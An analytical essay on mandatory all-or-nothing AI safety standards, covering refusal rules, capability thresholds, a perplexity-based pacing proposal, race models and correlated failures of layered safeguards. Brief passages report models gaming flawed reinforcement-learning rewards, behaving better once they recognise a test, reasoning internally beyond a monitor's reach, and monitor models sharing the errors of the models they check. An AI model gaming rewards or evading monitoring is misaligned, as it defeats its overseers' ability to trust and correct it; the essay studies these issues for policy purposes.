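# Mandatory all-or-nothing adoption of AI safety standards and whether it deters safer alternatives

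## What an all-or-nothing standards rule is

Governments and standards bodies increasingly set out what AI developers should do to keep their systems safe, such as how to test a model, which requests the model must decline, and who inside the company answers for its risks. An all-or-nothing standards rule is a law or regulation that treats a set of these requirements as one package. A developer complies with the law, or earns some legal benefit from it, by adopting the whole package, but not by adopting most of it and substituting its own measures for the rest. The main objection to such rules is that they may discourage developers from using a safer measure than the one required.

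A change that OpenAI made to ChatGPT in 2025 shows how the problem could arise. Until then, safety training had mainly taught models to judge whether a request was acceptable, then either answer it in full or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe where this approach failed. They gave OpenAI's model o3 two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic compound from a distance. o3 answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the other, which used slightly more suspicious wording.

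The researchers therefore changed the training reward. In "safe-completion" training, the reward is the answer's helpfulness score multiplied by its safety score, each between 0 and 1. The safety score depends on the answer's content rather than the user's apparent intent. A seriously harmful answer scores zero however useful it is, and a curt refusal scores low because it is unhelpful. The model learns to give general information while withholding operational detail, and to refuse outright only when it cannot safely meet any part of the request. OpenAI used the method in GPT-5 and judged it safer than refusal training.

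No law stopped OpenAI, but requirements to refuse do exist. A Chinese national standard for generative AI services, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), sorts questions into those a model must refuse and those it must answer. Its reference test sets a refusal rate of at least 95 percent for the first group and at most 5 percent for the second. A safe-completion model also refuses in the most obvious cases, but it is unclear how the Chinese standard would treat a harmless partial answer to a borderline question. Should a developer who is convinced that partial answers are safer be free to replace the refusal requirement and still keep legal credit for everything else it does?

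### Standards, bundles and variants

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission define a standard as a document that a recognised body approves by consensus and that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, adopt that definition but note that the term has no settled meaning and that other scholars include documents from industry consortia. In arguments about AI law, the term often covers requirements that a regulator wrote itself. Lawyers also distinguish a "standard", which is open-ended ("drive reasonably"), from a "rule", which is precise ("do not exceed 60 miles per hour"). Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, point out that AI standards resemble rules in this sense.

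A bundle is a set of safety standards that a rule treats as one package. Under an all-or-nothing rule, a developer must adopt the whole bundle to comply or to earn the legal benefit. Under a pick-and-choose rule, it may adopt individual provisions. A developer that meets nine of a bundle's ten standards gets credit for nine under a pick-and-choose rule but for none under an all-or-nothing rule. Both names come from American telephone regulation, where the dispute was over copying individual terms of a rival's contract.

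A variant is a set of measures that replaces or drops at least one standard in the bundle. Adding a measure to the bundle does not produce a variant, and much safety work only adds measures. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, describes a method that leaves a model's refusal boundary unchanged and steers the wording of the response towards explanation and constructive alternatives. A developer bound to a refusal requirement could adopt this method and still comply. New methods also don't always replace old ones. OpenAI's 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, for instance, describes training the model to apply a stricter refusal boundary to users flagged as potentially high risk. The dispute over all-or-nothing rules concerns the narrower set of cases where a developer cannot use both the better measure and the required one.

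### Four choices that every rule makes

Whoever drafts a rule about standards has to settle four things, even if only by default.

The unit of adoption is the smallest piece that a firm may take or leave. It can be a single measure, a chapter, a standard or the whole bundle. A company can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI chapter by chapter, for instance. Bundling can also happen inside a single document, as it does in the Chinese standard. In its reference assessment of model output, the assessor marks the item compliant only if the developer achieves all five results: written policies, a sufficient share of acceptable outputs, technical measures for accuracy and reliability, the required refusal rates, and proper labelling of images and video. A developer that missed only the refusal rate would fail the item, even if its outputs were cleaner than required.

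Adopting a standard can have different legal effects. A legislature can turn a voluntary standard into a duty by citing it in a statute, as Roberts and Ziosi observe. It can instead offer a safe harbour, which protects firms that follow a named standard from liability or penalties. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) explains the EU's presumption of conformity, under which standards are optional but authorities assume that a provider who follows the officially adopted ones meets the corresponding requirements of the Act. A court may also give a recognised standard a weaker effect, treating adherence as evidence of reasonable care without letting it decide the case. The legal effect largely determines the consequences of using a variant. A firm risks a penalty if it departs from a duty, but if it forgoes a presumption, it only has to show by other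 means that it obeys the law.

The drafter must also decide whether developers may depart from the standard, and how. Some rules allow no departure, so the developer must follow the specification until the regulator amends it. Others allow a waiver, a negotiated exception, or a finding of equivalence, meaning that the variant is at least as safe as the standard it replaces. Mueller and Yoo, who strongly criticize government specifications, acknowledge in a note that waivers can make such specifications less likely to freeze technology in place.

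Finally, someone has to judge the departure, whether that is the developer, the regulator, a licensed private verifier, or a court after something has gone wrong. Judging equivalence is hard when the standard sets no acceptable level of risk, because there is little to measure a variant against. Pouget and Zuhdi report that the European bodies writing standards for the AI Act were reluctant to set thresholds for acceptable risk to fundamental rights because they felt they lacked both the expertise and the authority.

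These choices can offset one another. A rule that requires the whole bundle but lets an expert body approve substitutes within weeks may leave a developer freer than a rule that applies measure by measure and allows no substitutes. We can't infer how rigid a rule is in practice from the label "all-or-nothing", which means only that the measures must be adopted as a bundle.

### Measures, results and processes

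Rules also differ in what they require. A prescriptive rule specifies the measure a firm must take, while a result-based rule specifies an outcome and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. A process-based rule, which *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) calls management-based, requires the firm to assess the risks its business creates and write its own plan for handling them.

*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) gives AI examples of rules that prescribe a measure, a result or a process. A regulation that prescribes a measure might require a chatbot to give crisis hotline information when a user asks for instructions for self-harm. One that prescribes a result might require an AI-assisted braking system to pass the same test as any other car brake. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act prescribes a process by requiring providers of high-risk systems to continuously find, evaluate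 and reduce risks.

Actual bundles mix these types of requirement. The Chinese standard requires providers to separate the training environment from the one where the model runs (a measure), to keep at least 90 percent of sampled outputs free of 31 listed risks (a result), and to have a management strategy for model updates (a process). A requirement can include a number without being result-based. Developers can use any training method to reach the 90 percent figure, because it concerns only whether outputs are acceptable. The 95 percent refusal rate is different because refusing is only one way to avoid harm. A safe-completion model could do well on the output test and still score lower on the refusal test.

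Bundling matters most for prescriptive rules. If a bundle requires ten results, a developer can change its methods and still comply, because none of the requirements specifies a method. Under a process requirement, the developer can write the new method into its own risk plan. But if the bundle prescribes ten measures, a developer that replaces one of them loses credit for the other nine under an all-or-nothing rule. The difference is one of degree, since a process rule can be partly prescriptive. Coglianese and Crum mention that a regulator could require specific practices such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. A developer with a better way of finding weaknesses would then face the same problem.

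Regulators often cannot simply require results from AI. Mueller and Yoo contrast air pollution, where a regulator can set an emissions limit, with AI, whose risks have too many dimensions for a simple metric. They add that a target alone leaves small firms unsure how to meet it. Engineers can check conventional software component by component, but, as Pouget and Zuhdi explain, they have to judge a machine-learning system by testing its behaviour, and tests reveal little about situations nobody tried. Many AI standards therefore focus on governance processes and stay vague on technical detail. Prescribed measures remain attractive where the danger and the remedy are both well understood, as with the crisis hotline, and an inspector can verify them cheaply.

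### Cost, obstruction and safety

Critics of bundles tend to conflate the claims that bundles raise costs, that they block alternative measures, and that the blocked measures would have been safer.

The claim about cost is the easiest to believe. Specialist staff and outside advice are expensive, especially for small firms. Mueller and Yoo also warn that a large firm may steer a standard towards requirements that burden its smaller rivals. A bundle that makes AI safer can still have these effects, since safety usually costs money. Spending on the bundle might leave less money for better protection, but that is a claim about safety and needs separate evidence.

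Bundles plausibly also block measures that differ from the ones they require, and prescriptive rules do so almost by definition. Mueller and Yoo argue that a regulated firm must keep to a mandated specification even after it becomes outdated or proves poorly suited to a new use. But safety rules are partly meant to block substitutes, and a rule that blocked only inferior ones would be working well.

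The charge that bundling harms safety therefore depends on the remaining claim, that the blocked measures would have been safer. *R(B)* is the residual risk (the risk left once the safety measures are in place) when a developer follows the bundle, and *R(V)* is the residual risk under the variant *V* it would have chosen instead. Bundling has made that developer's system less safe only if *R(V)* < *R(B)* and the rule is why the developer did not use *V*. Coglianese and Crum give a hypothetical example of how this could happen, a flat ban on racial variables in AI models. The ban would not end discrimination, because a model can pick up the same patterns from postcodes, and the ban might keep developers from finding and correcting the bias. The mechanism is credible, but they do not measure its effect.

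Safe-completion training is a rare case in which someone did compare the safety measures. Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in the safety method. Human reviewers rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87 percent for the refusal-trained model, which the researchers describe as a match. The share of answers rated clearly unsafe fell by a third. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the two versions were equally safe. The gap was much larger between the models OpenAI released: among unsafe answers to those prompts, 14.7 percent of GPT-5's carried moderate or high harm, against 42.7 percent of o3's. But GPT-5 and o3 also differ in architecture, data and general ability, so the training method cannot explain the whole gap. Safe-completion training did slightly worse on openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, though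 the researchers think the extra failures were mild. A regulator who counted only violations on those requests could reasonably have rejected the method. On balance, the evidence favours safe-completion training, more because its failures are less severe than because they are less frequent.

### Mandatory or voluntary

Calls for common binding rules come largely from legislators. Coglianese and Crum cite US senators Elizabeth Warren and Chuck Schumer, who have asked for government "guardrails" on AI. Coglianese and Crum themselves prefer mandatory risk management and would reserve fixed requirements for well-understood problems.

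One practical argument for making AI standards mandatory is that few companies reportedly adopt international ones voluntarily. Roberts and Ziosi, both at Oxford, heard this in a case study of fairness in language models, for which they interviewed 50 people who write AI standards, work in competing bodies, or apply standards in government and industry. The interviewees saw two remedies, legal mandates and certification schemes. There are no public data on which companies have adopted which standards, so the finding relies on accounts from insiders, some of whom have an interest in seeing standards used.

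Mueller and Yoo argue for voluntary private standards. They say that rival standards can compete, as Wi-Fi and Bluetooth once did for home networks, and that a bad one fails for lack of users, whereas a bad government specification binds everyone. They answer the objection that firms will drift towards the weakest standard by arguing that liability law still applies, that the public would punish a firm for choosing a laxer standard, and that regulators can always step in. Their answer relies heavily on the last point, so the voluntary system depends on a credible threat of a mandatory one. Wi-Fi is also a weaker comparison than it seems, because firms adopt connection standards unprompted in order to sell their devices. Roberts and Ziosi stress that AI safety standards mostly concern harm to other people, and that firms usually need some outside pressure to adopt them.

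The same interviews give a reason to be careful about what goes into a mandatory bundle. ISO standards take 18 to 36 months to write, which is slow compared with the pace of AI development. Roberts and Ziosi propose that traditional standards bodies keep to "trailing-edge" matters, where practice has settled, and leave "leading-edge" testing methods to faster organisations such as industry consortia and government AI safety institutes. A bundle that followed this division would contain fewer of the measures that a developer is likely to want to replace.

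## How a wholesale requirement can deter a safer design

Suppose a developer has found a better measure than one the bundle prescribes. Whether the developer uses it depends largely on what each choice would cost the developer, and an invented example shows how those costs can favor the prescribed measure. All amounts are in millions of dollars, and residual risk means the expected harm over the life of the system.

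Following the bundle costs the developer 10 and leaves a residual risk of 30. The variant is cheaper and safer, costing 8 and leaving a risk of 20. But under an all-or-nothing rule the variant earns no legal credit, and the developer's lawyers put the expected penalty at 15 (the fine or damages, multiplied by the chance of having to pay). The developer compares 10 with 8 + 15 = 23 and picks the bundle, which leaves the public with 10 more units of risk than the variant would.

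One might hope that a responsible developer would choose the variant anyway. Let λ be the share of the residual risk that the developer treats as its own loss, whether because of lawsuits, lost customers or conscience. Write *C(B)* and *C(V)* for the costs of the bundle and the variant, and *P* for the expected penalty. The developer picks the variant only if

*P* < [*C(B)* − *C(V)*] + λ[*R(B)* − *R(V)*]

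With these numbers, the condition is 15 < 2 + 10λ, which is false even when λ is 1, so a developer that counted all the harm to the public as its own would still follow the bundle. A developer that ignored the harm would follow it at any penalty above 2.

Much of the deterrent in this example comes from bundling. Suppose the bundle contains ten standards and the variant replaces one. If a pick-and-choose rule attached a tenth of the penalty to each standard, the variant would cost 8 + 1.5 = 9.5, and the developer would choose it. But real penalties rarely divide so evenly. If the replaced standard alone carries a penalty of more than 2, a developer that ignores the harm will keep the required measure even under the pick-and-choose rule.

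An approval route can remove the deterrent if applying costs little enough. Suppose the developer builds the variant at a cost of 8 and asks a regulator to find it equivalent to the bundle. Applying costs 1, including paperwork and delay, and the chance of approval is 80 percent. If the regulator refuses, the developer has to spend another 4 retrofitting the system to match the bundle. The expected cost is 8 + 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 9.8, slightly less than the bundle's 10, so the developer applies. If applying cost 2, the expected cost would be 10.8, and the developer wouldn't apply.

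| Choice | Developer's expected cost | Expected residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the bundle | 10 | 30 |
| Use the variant without approval | 23 | 20 |
| Apply for approval, fee of 1 | 9.8 | 22 |
| Apply for approval, fee of 2 | 10.8 | 22 |

Raising the fee by 1 therefore lowers the public's expected safety by 8 units. A small increase can deter the developer because the variant saves it only 2, while most of the benefit goes to other people. The developer breaks even at a fee of 1.2, and at a fee of 1 it applies only if the chance of approval exceeds 75 percent. A developer that bore a fifth of the residual risk would apply even at a fee of 2, since its total would be 15.2 against 16 for the bundle. These calculations assume that the developer is honest and its risk estimates are right. Otherwise, the same penalty may keep out a variant that is worse than the bundle.

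### Adding a measure or replacing one

The deterrent disappears if the developer can add the new measure to the bundle, because it then keeps all its legal credit and only has to decide whether the extra safety is worth the extra money. Suppose the new measure costs 3 and, added to the bundle, lowers the residual risk from 30 to 20. A developer that bears half the residual risk gains 5, so it adds the measure. It spends 13 where the variant would have cost 8, so the rule wastes money but does not make the system less safe.

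A developer that bears only a fifth of the risk gains 2, which is less than 3, so it leaves the measure out. Without the penalty, this developer would have used the variant because it was cheaper. The all-or-nothing rule reduces safety here, even though the two measures are technically compatible, because using both costs more than the extra safety is worth to the developer.

A wholesale requirement deters a safer design most strongly when the design conflicts with a required measure. A model cannot both refuse a borderline request and give the partial answer that safe-completion training teaches it to give. A duty to keep full conversation records for auditors would conflict with a design that protects users by deleting those records. Where the two are compatible, a critic of the requirement should be able to explain why the developer could not add the preferred measure to the required ones.

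Limited staff time can also force a company to choose between safety measures. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of the safety policy at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, thinks this may have happened with security under the earlier policy. That policy pushed the company towards a few prominent protections against model theft, such as limits on how fast data can leave its network. Karnofsky worries that less glamorous improvements, which would have helped against many kinds of attack, got too little attention as a result. This is one insider's judgement about a voluntary policy, and he still considers the network limits a reasonable bet.

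### Staying below the threshold

Many AI safety rules apply their strictest requirements only to models above some threshold, such as a certain ability to help people make biological weapons. If a whole package of safeguards takes effect at that threshold, the developer has a reason to judge its model to be below it. Suppose the package costs $10 million and the test results are ambiguous. Judging the model to be below the threshold saves the full $10 million. If the package were split into ten safeguards of equal cost, each taking effect at a different level, resolving an ambiguous result in the developer's favour at any one level would save only $1 million. The developer could still do this at every level, but no single judgement would matter as much. Phasing in safeguards this way works only if each one is useful without the others.

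Before 2026, Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy said that once a model reached a given capability level, the company had to have the matching safeguards in place or pause. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports Anthropic's view that this created a perverse incentive not to declare that it had reached the higher levels, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause.

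In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher recounts that Karnofsky has described "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant capabilities. Karnofsky also says he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. His account is good evidence that the incentive existed, since a company gains little by admitting to such pressure, but he was also defending the decision to change the policy. Outsiders cannot check whether the pressure ever altered a classification.

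By contrast, in May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter safeguards for its model Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model had crossed the threshold, because it could no longer rule this out. Those safeguards were demanding but achievable. The next levels would have required protection against state-backed attackers, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that in the time available without nearly halting development. A developer's temptation to stay below a threshold seems to depend heavily on whether it can realistically meet the requirements above it.

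In February, Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of the policy, which separates what the whole industry should do from what Anthropic commits to doing alone. Anthropic now publishes reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap of safety goals, which it may revise, and it has dropped the commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fall short. In version 3.1, Anthropic stated more clearly that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. The company now has less to lose by declaring a high risk, which should make its reports more candid, but such a declaration also commits it to less.

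Gallagher, who writes for the watchdog group the Midas Project, argues instead that the old policy failed because it bound only Anthropic, and any company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. Anthropic gave the same competitive reason for the change. A law that bound every developer would remove much of that disadvantage, but each company would still be tempted to judge its model below the threshold to save the cost of the safeguards. Addressing that temptation requires having someone outside the company make the judgement, or making the requirements increase less abruptly at the threshold.

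Gallagher's other cases show that developers can also dispute what a threshold means. In February 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity, and its own framework seemed to require safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) for models at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods. xAI, the maker of the Grok models, had promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, arguing that the limit did not cover coding models. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent. A score that close to the limit might be chance, or xAI might have trained the model until it just passed.

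### Designing for the yardstick

A rule that limits one measurable quantity also gives developers a reason to make progress in ways the measurement misses. OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about this effect in late 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards.

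Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower values mean better prediction. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. If a model always gave the next token a probability of one half, its loss would be about 0.69 and its perplexity 2.

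Pachocki suggested common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that on OpenAI's test data, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what it calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and a model at about 0.76 began to resolve open mathematical problems. OpenAI expects further such abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal does not settle what the milestone is, how to measure it, or who would verify it.

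Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The proposed measure covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks such as coding and receives rewards for doing them well.

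*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of loss with Anthropic's internal version of a general capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had losses between about 0.902 and 0.904 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on the index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A minimum permitted loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet rose from 130 to 140 on the index with almost no change in loss.

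A limit on pretraining might push developers towards smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning, an approach Kaplan thinks may be riskier. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for scoring well, and if the reward is badly designed, the model can learn to raise its score without doing what the developers intended. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply, the company has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

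There is also some evidence that larger pretrained models behave better. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, another Chinese report, lists scores from Anthropic's automated misalignment tests. The scores fall as the pretrained models get larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that the models' growing awareness of being tested makes the scores harder to interpret, since a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Results from four models from one company, which differ in more than size, cannot establish that a limit on pretraining would make AI less safe.

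Some of Kaplan's evidence gives a good reason to tie progress in pretraining to progress in monitoring, as Pachocki wants. Kaplan accepts that a stronger pretrained model can do more of its reasoning internally, without writing it out where a monitor could read it. Pachocki also acknowledged in his post that perplexity misses some gains in capability, and he proposed using other measurements alongside it. Kaplan's numbers therefore damage the case for a limit on loss alone more than the case for the proposal as Pachocki worded it.

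Developers could also worsen a model's perplexity without making the model less capable. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) argue that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z". Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so stay within the limit. They still think a perplexity limit would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing development. They also think it would be harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use).

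Kaplan would track loss together with the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A developer that got around one of these measurements might still be caught by another. Requiring several measurements at once may therefore make up for the narrowness of any single one, which is an argument for bundling.

### Sanctions and commitments in a model of the AI race

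Regulators have to rely on thresholds and other indirect measures because they can't observe risk directly. A simpler policy would penalise every developer that skips safety precautions. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses evolutionary game theory to show how such a policy could backfire.

In their model, two developers race to build a dominant AI system. Each either takes safety precautions in every round or never takes them. A developer that takes precautions pays *c* per round and moves at speed 1, while one that skips them moves at a speed *s* greater than 1. The race takes *W* rounds at the safe speed. The winner receives a prize *B*, which the two split if they finish together. They also share a small market income *b* each round. With probability *p*, a developer that skips precautions suffers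 a disaster and loses everything it has gained. The model covers short races, in which the prize far outweighs the income from the rounds.

Han and colleagues illustrate the model with *s* = 1.5, *W* = 100, *B* = 10,000, *b* = 4 and *c* = 1. If both developers are careful, each earns 51 per round on average. At a 50 percent risk of disaster, two careless developers earn 38.5 each, but a careless developer racing a careful one earns 76.2 while its rival earns 0.6. Each does better by being careless whatever the other does, so both end up with 38.5 instead of 51. At a 20 percent risk, two careless developers earn 61.6 each, more than two careful ones, so their individual and joint interests no longer conflict.

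When *p* is below 1 − 1/*s*, which is one third in this example, skipping precautions is best for the developers individually and together. When *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), about 78 percent here, developers who imitate whoever is most successful end up taking precautions without being required to. Self-interest leads them away from the jointly best outcome only when *p* is between those values.

Sanctioning all careless behaviour helps in the middle zone but can reduce welfare in the low-risk zone, because it pushes developers from 61.6 towards 51. A regulator could avoid this by punishing only where the risk is high enough, but it would need to know the risk and the speed of development in advance, which it usually doesn't with a new technology.

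Han and colleagues study voluntary commitments as an alternative. Before the race, each developer may offer to take precautions, and the agreement holds only if both sides accept. A developer that breaks the agreement faces a sanction from the other developer or an outside institution, but one that openly declines faces no penalty. In a simulated population of developers that copy successful strategies, commitments avoid over-regulation in the low-risk zone and produce more safety in the middle zone than punishment alone.

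A developer willing to commit takes precautions only if it gets an agreement. At a risk of 50 percent, a developer that declines therefore faces a careless rival and earns 38.5, rather than the 76.2 it would earn against a careful one. Committing earns it 51, minus the cost of setting up the agreement. At a risk of 20 percent, declining earns 61.6 and committing 51, so developers decline. The regulator doesn't need to know the risk in either case, though developers have to learn which strategy earns more. The sanction is still essential, because a developer that promised to be careful and then cheated would earn 76.2 if nobody punished it.

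The model gives limited support to critics of all-or-nothing rules. Developers in it either take precautions or skip them, and precautions are always slower and more expensive. Because no option is both cheaper and safer, the model cannot show that a rule would block one. It also counts only developers' earnings as welfare. A disaster wipes out the careless developer's gains but harms nobody else, whereas most AI safety rules exist to protect other people. If the model included harm to the public, the range of conditions in which skipping precautions is best for everyone would shrink and might vanish. The model also assumes that others can tell when a developer breaks its promise, which is hard when the precautions happen inside a company. The model does show that the same sanction can help or hurt, depending on a risk level that the regulator may not know.

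### Adaptive headlights in the United States

A U.S. safety rule kept a promising safety measure, adaptive headlights, out of American cars for years. These headlights use a camera to detect other vehicles and dim only the part of the beam that would dazzle their drivers, leaving the rest of the road lit almost as brightly as with high beams. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 108 did not allow this because it was written around separate low and high beams and capped the brightness of the low beam at fixed test points. An adaptive beam is designed to exceed some of those caps where there is nobody to dazzle.

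Toyota petitioned the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to amend the standard in 2013. NHTSA proposed an amendment in October 2018. In the infrastructure law of November 2021, Congress ordered the agency to complete the amendment, and NHTSA issued the final rule in February 2022, almost nine years after the petition. European drivers had the technology throughout. Audi, for example, put adaptive LED headlights on its A8 in 2013. Some manufacturers sold cars in America with similar hardware but without the adaptive function.

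Adaptive headlights plausibly improve safety, but the evidence is indirect. In 2019 the American motoring association AAA found that adaptive headlights on European cars lit the road up to 86 percent better than American low beams when another vehicle was approaching. The test did not measure how many crashes the extra light would prevent. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, has found that cars whose headlights it rates good have about 19 percent fewer night-time single-vehicle crashes per mile than cars whose headlights it rates poor. That comparison covers ordinary headlights, so it supports better lighting in general. NHTSA also had a reason for caution, because an adaptive system that fails to detect an oncoming car will blind the oncoming driver.

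Two years after the amendment, American buyers could still find almost no cars with the full adaptive function. The electric vehicle maker Rivian was among the first to offer it, on its 2025 models. The new American tests differ from the European ones, and carmakers complained that they could not simply switch on the systems they already sold in Europe. The amendment ended the ban, but carmakers still had to pay to redesign and retest their headlights.

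This looks like a case against bundling. American carmakers have to certify that each car meets every safety standard that applies to it, so they cannot sell a car that fails one, however well it does on the others. The carmaker also could not add the new measure while keeping the old one, because the low beam cannot both exceed the caps and stay within them.

But treating each standard separately would not have helped. A car with adaptive headlights would still have violated Standard No. 108, and that violation alone kept it off the market. In the terms of the worked example, the one missing standard already carried the full penalty. A pick-and-choose rule would have allowed the technology only by making the lighting standard optional, which would also have let carmakers sell headlights that dazzled other drivers. The delay came from a single outdated standard that specified the beam too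 narrowly, and from an agency that took almost nine years to amend it.

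## Why safety standards are bundled: measures that depend on one another

The best argument for making developers adopt a whole bundle is that safety measures often depend on one another, so dropping or replacing one may weaken another. A regulator that examined each measure separately would miss this and might approve a replacement that did better than the original when tested alone but made the whole system less safe.

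### Complements and substitutes

Two measures are complements if each does more good when the other is present. Let *S*(*x*, *y*) be the amount of harm that a pair of measures prevents, where *x* and *y* are 1 if the developer uses the measure and 0 if it doesn't. The measures are complements if

*S*(1, 1) − *S*(0, 1) > *S*(1, 0) − *S*(0, 0)

The left side is what one measure adds when the other is in place, and the right side is what it adds on its own. If the left side is smaller, the measures are substitutes. If the two sides are equal, the measures don't interact and a regulator can judge each one separately.

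A filter on a model's answers is more useful when the model is also protected against theft, and vice versa. The filter runs on the company's servers, so a thief who copies the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) can run the model elsewhere without the filter. Securing the weights also does little on its own, because without a filter any customer can get dangerous answers from the model without stealing it.

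In a hypothetical example, the expected harm is 100 with neither measure, 90 with only the filter, 100 with only weight security, and 20 with both. The filter prevents 10 units of harm by itself but 80 once the weights are secure. If each measure costs 15 in the same units, either one alone costs more than the harm it prevents, while the pair prevents 80 units of harm for 30. Linked requirements protect only if a developer adopts them together, and this pair nearly fits that definition, since the filter alone prevents only a little harm. It makes sense to bundle such requirements, much as American nuclear rules let a plant use part of a newer engineering code only if it also meets all the related requirements.

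The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts used complementarity in 1990 to explain why manufacturers were changing so many practices at once. Flexible machines make short production runs cheaper, and short runs make it easier to keep inventories small and update products often. Milgrom and Roberts assumed that every pair of choices was complementary in this way and that the firm could combine them freely to maximise profit. When one practice becomes cheaper, such a firm tends to do more of all of them. A factory that changes only one practice may earn less than it would under either the old system or the new one. The theory also covers all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to buy a machine. *Structural models of complementary choices* (2014) notes that where choices vary smoothly, complementarity means a positive cross-partial derivative, so doing slightly more of one thing raises the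 return on doing more of the other.

Complementarity is a strong argument against dropping an AI safety measure but a weak one against improving it. If a developer replaces its filter with a better one, securing the weights becomes even more worthwhile. The measures in a bundle are also unlikely to all complement one another. Ten standards form 45 pairs, many of which will barely interact. For instance, a requirement to label AI-generated images has almost nothing to do with the security of the weights.

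### When a better safeguard makes the system less safe

Many safeguards back one another up. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests using several independent, overlapping layers of defence, so that if one fails, others still work. Under the definition above, backups are substitutes. A safeguard that fails 10 percent of the time cuts the chance of failure from 100 percent to 10 percent if it is the only one, but from 1 percent to 0.1 percent if it is the third such safeguard. Even so, a developer can't safely replace one backup without checking the others, because their combined strength depends on whether they fail at the same time.

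*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that if safeguards fail independently, the chance that they all fail is the product of their individual failure rates. For example, three independent safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time would all fail together 0.1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

The developer then replaces A with a new safeguard that fails only 5 percent of the time. But the new safeguard and B fail together 4 percent of the time. C is still independent of both, so the whole system fails 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.4 percent of the time. The system now fails four times as often, even though the new safeguard fails half as often as A did, because A stopped 90 percent of the attacks that got past B and its replacement stops only 60 percent.

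Testing the new safeguard by itself would be misleading because it would make it look better than A, missing about 50 of 1,000 test attacks instead of about 100. Testing the whole system would take far longer to reveal the problem, since 1,000 attacks would produce about one complete failure before the change and four after it. Testing the new safeguard together with B would be more practical, since about 40 of the 1,000 attacks would get past both, compared with about 10 for A and B. But the tester would have to suspect that particular pair or check every pair.

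Something similar could happen when a developer uses one language model to monitor another and then upgrades the monitor. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent expected from random guessing. The mistakes of more accurate models were more alike, even when the models came from different companies. When one model graded the others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked their answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns of the same problem when similar models write, defend and test software.

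These results come from exam questions and show how similar the models' mistakes are, not how often the models fail together. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measures joint failure more directly. All 15 models in this benchmark got the same 1.6 percent of the questions wrong. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on only about 0.003 percent of questions, even if each model was wrong half the time. One likely reason is that some questions are harder than others, but attacks also vary in how hard they are to stop.

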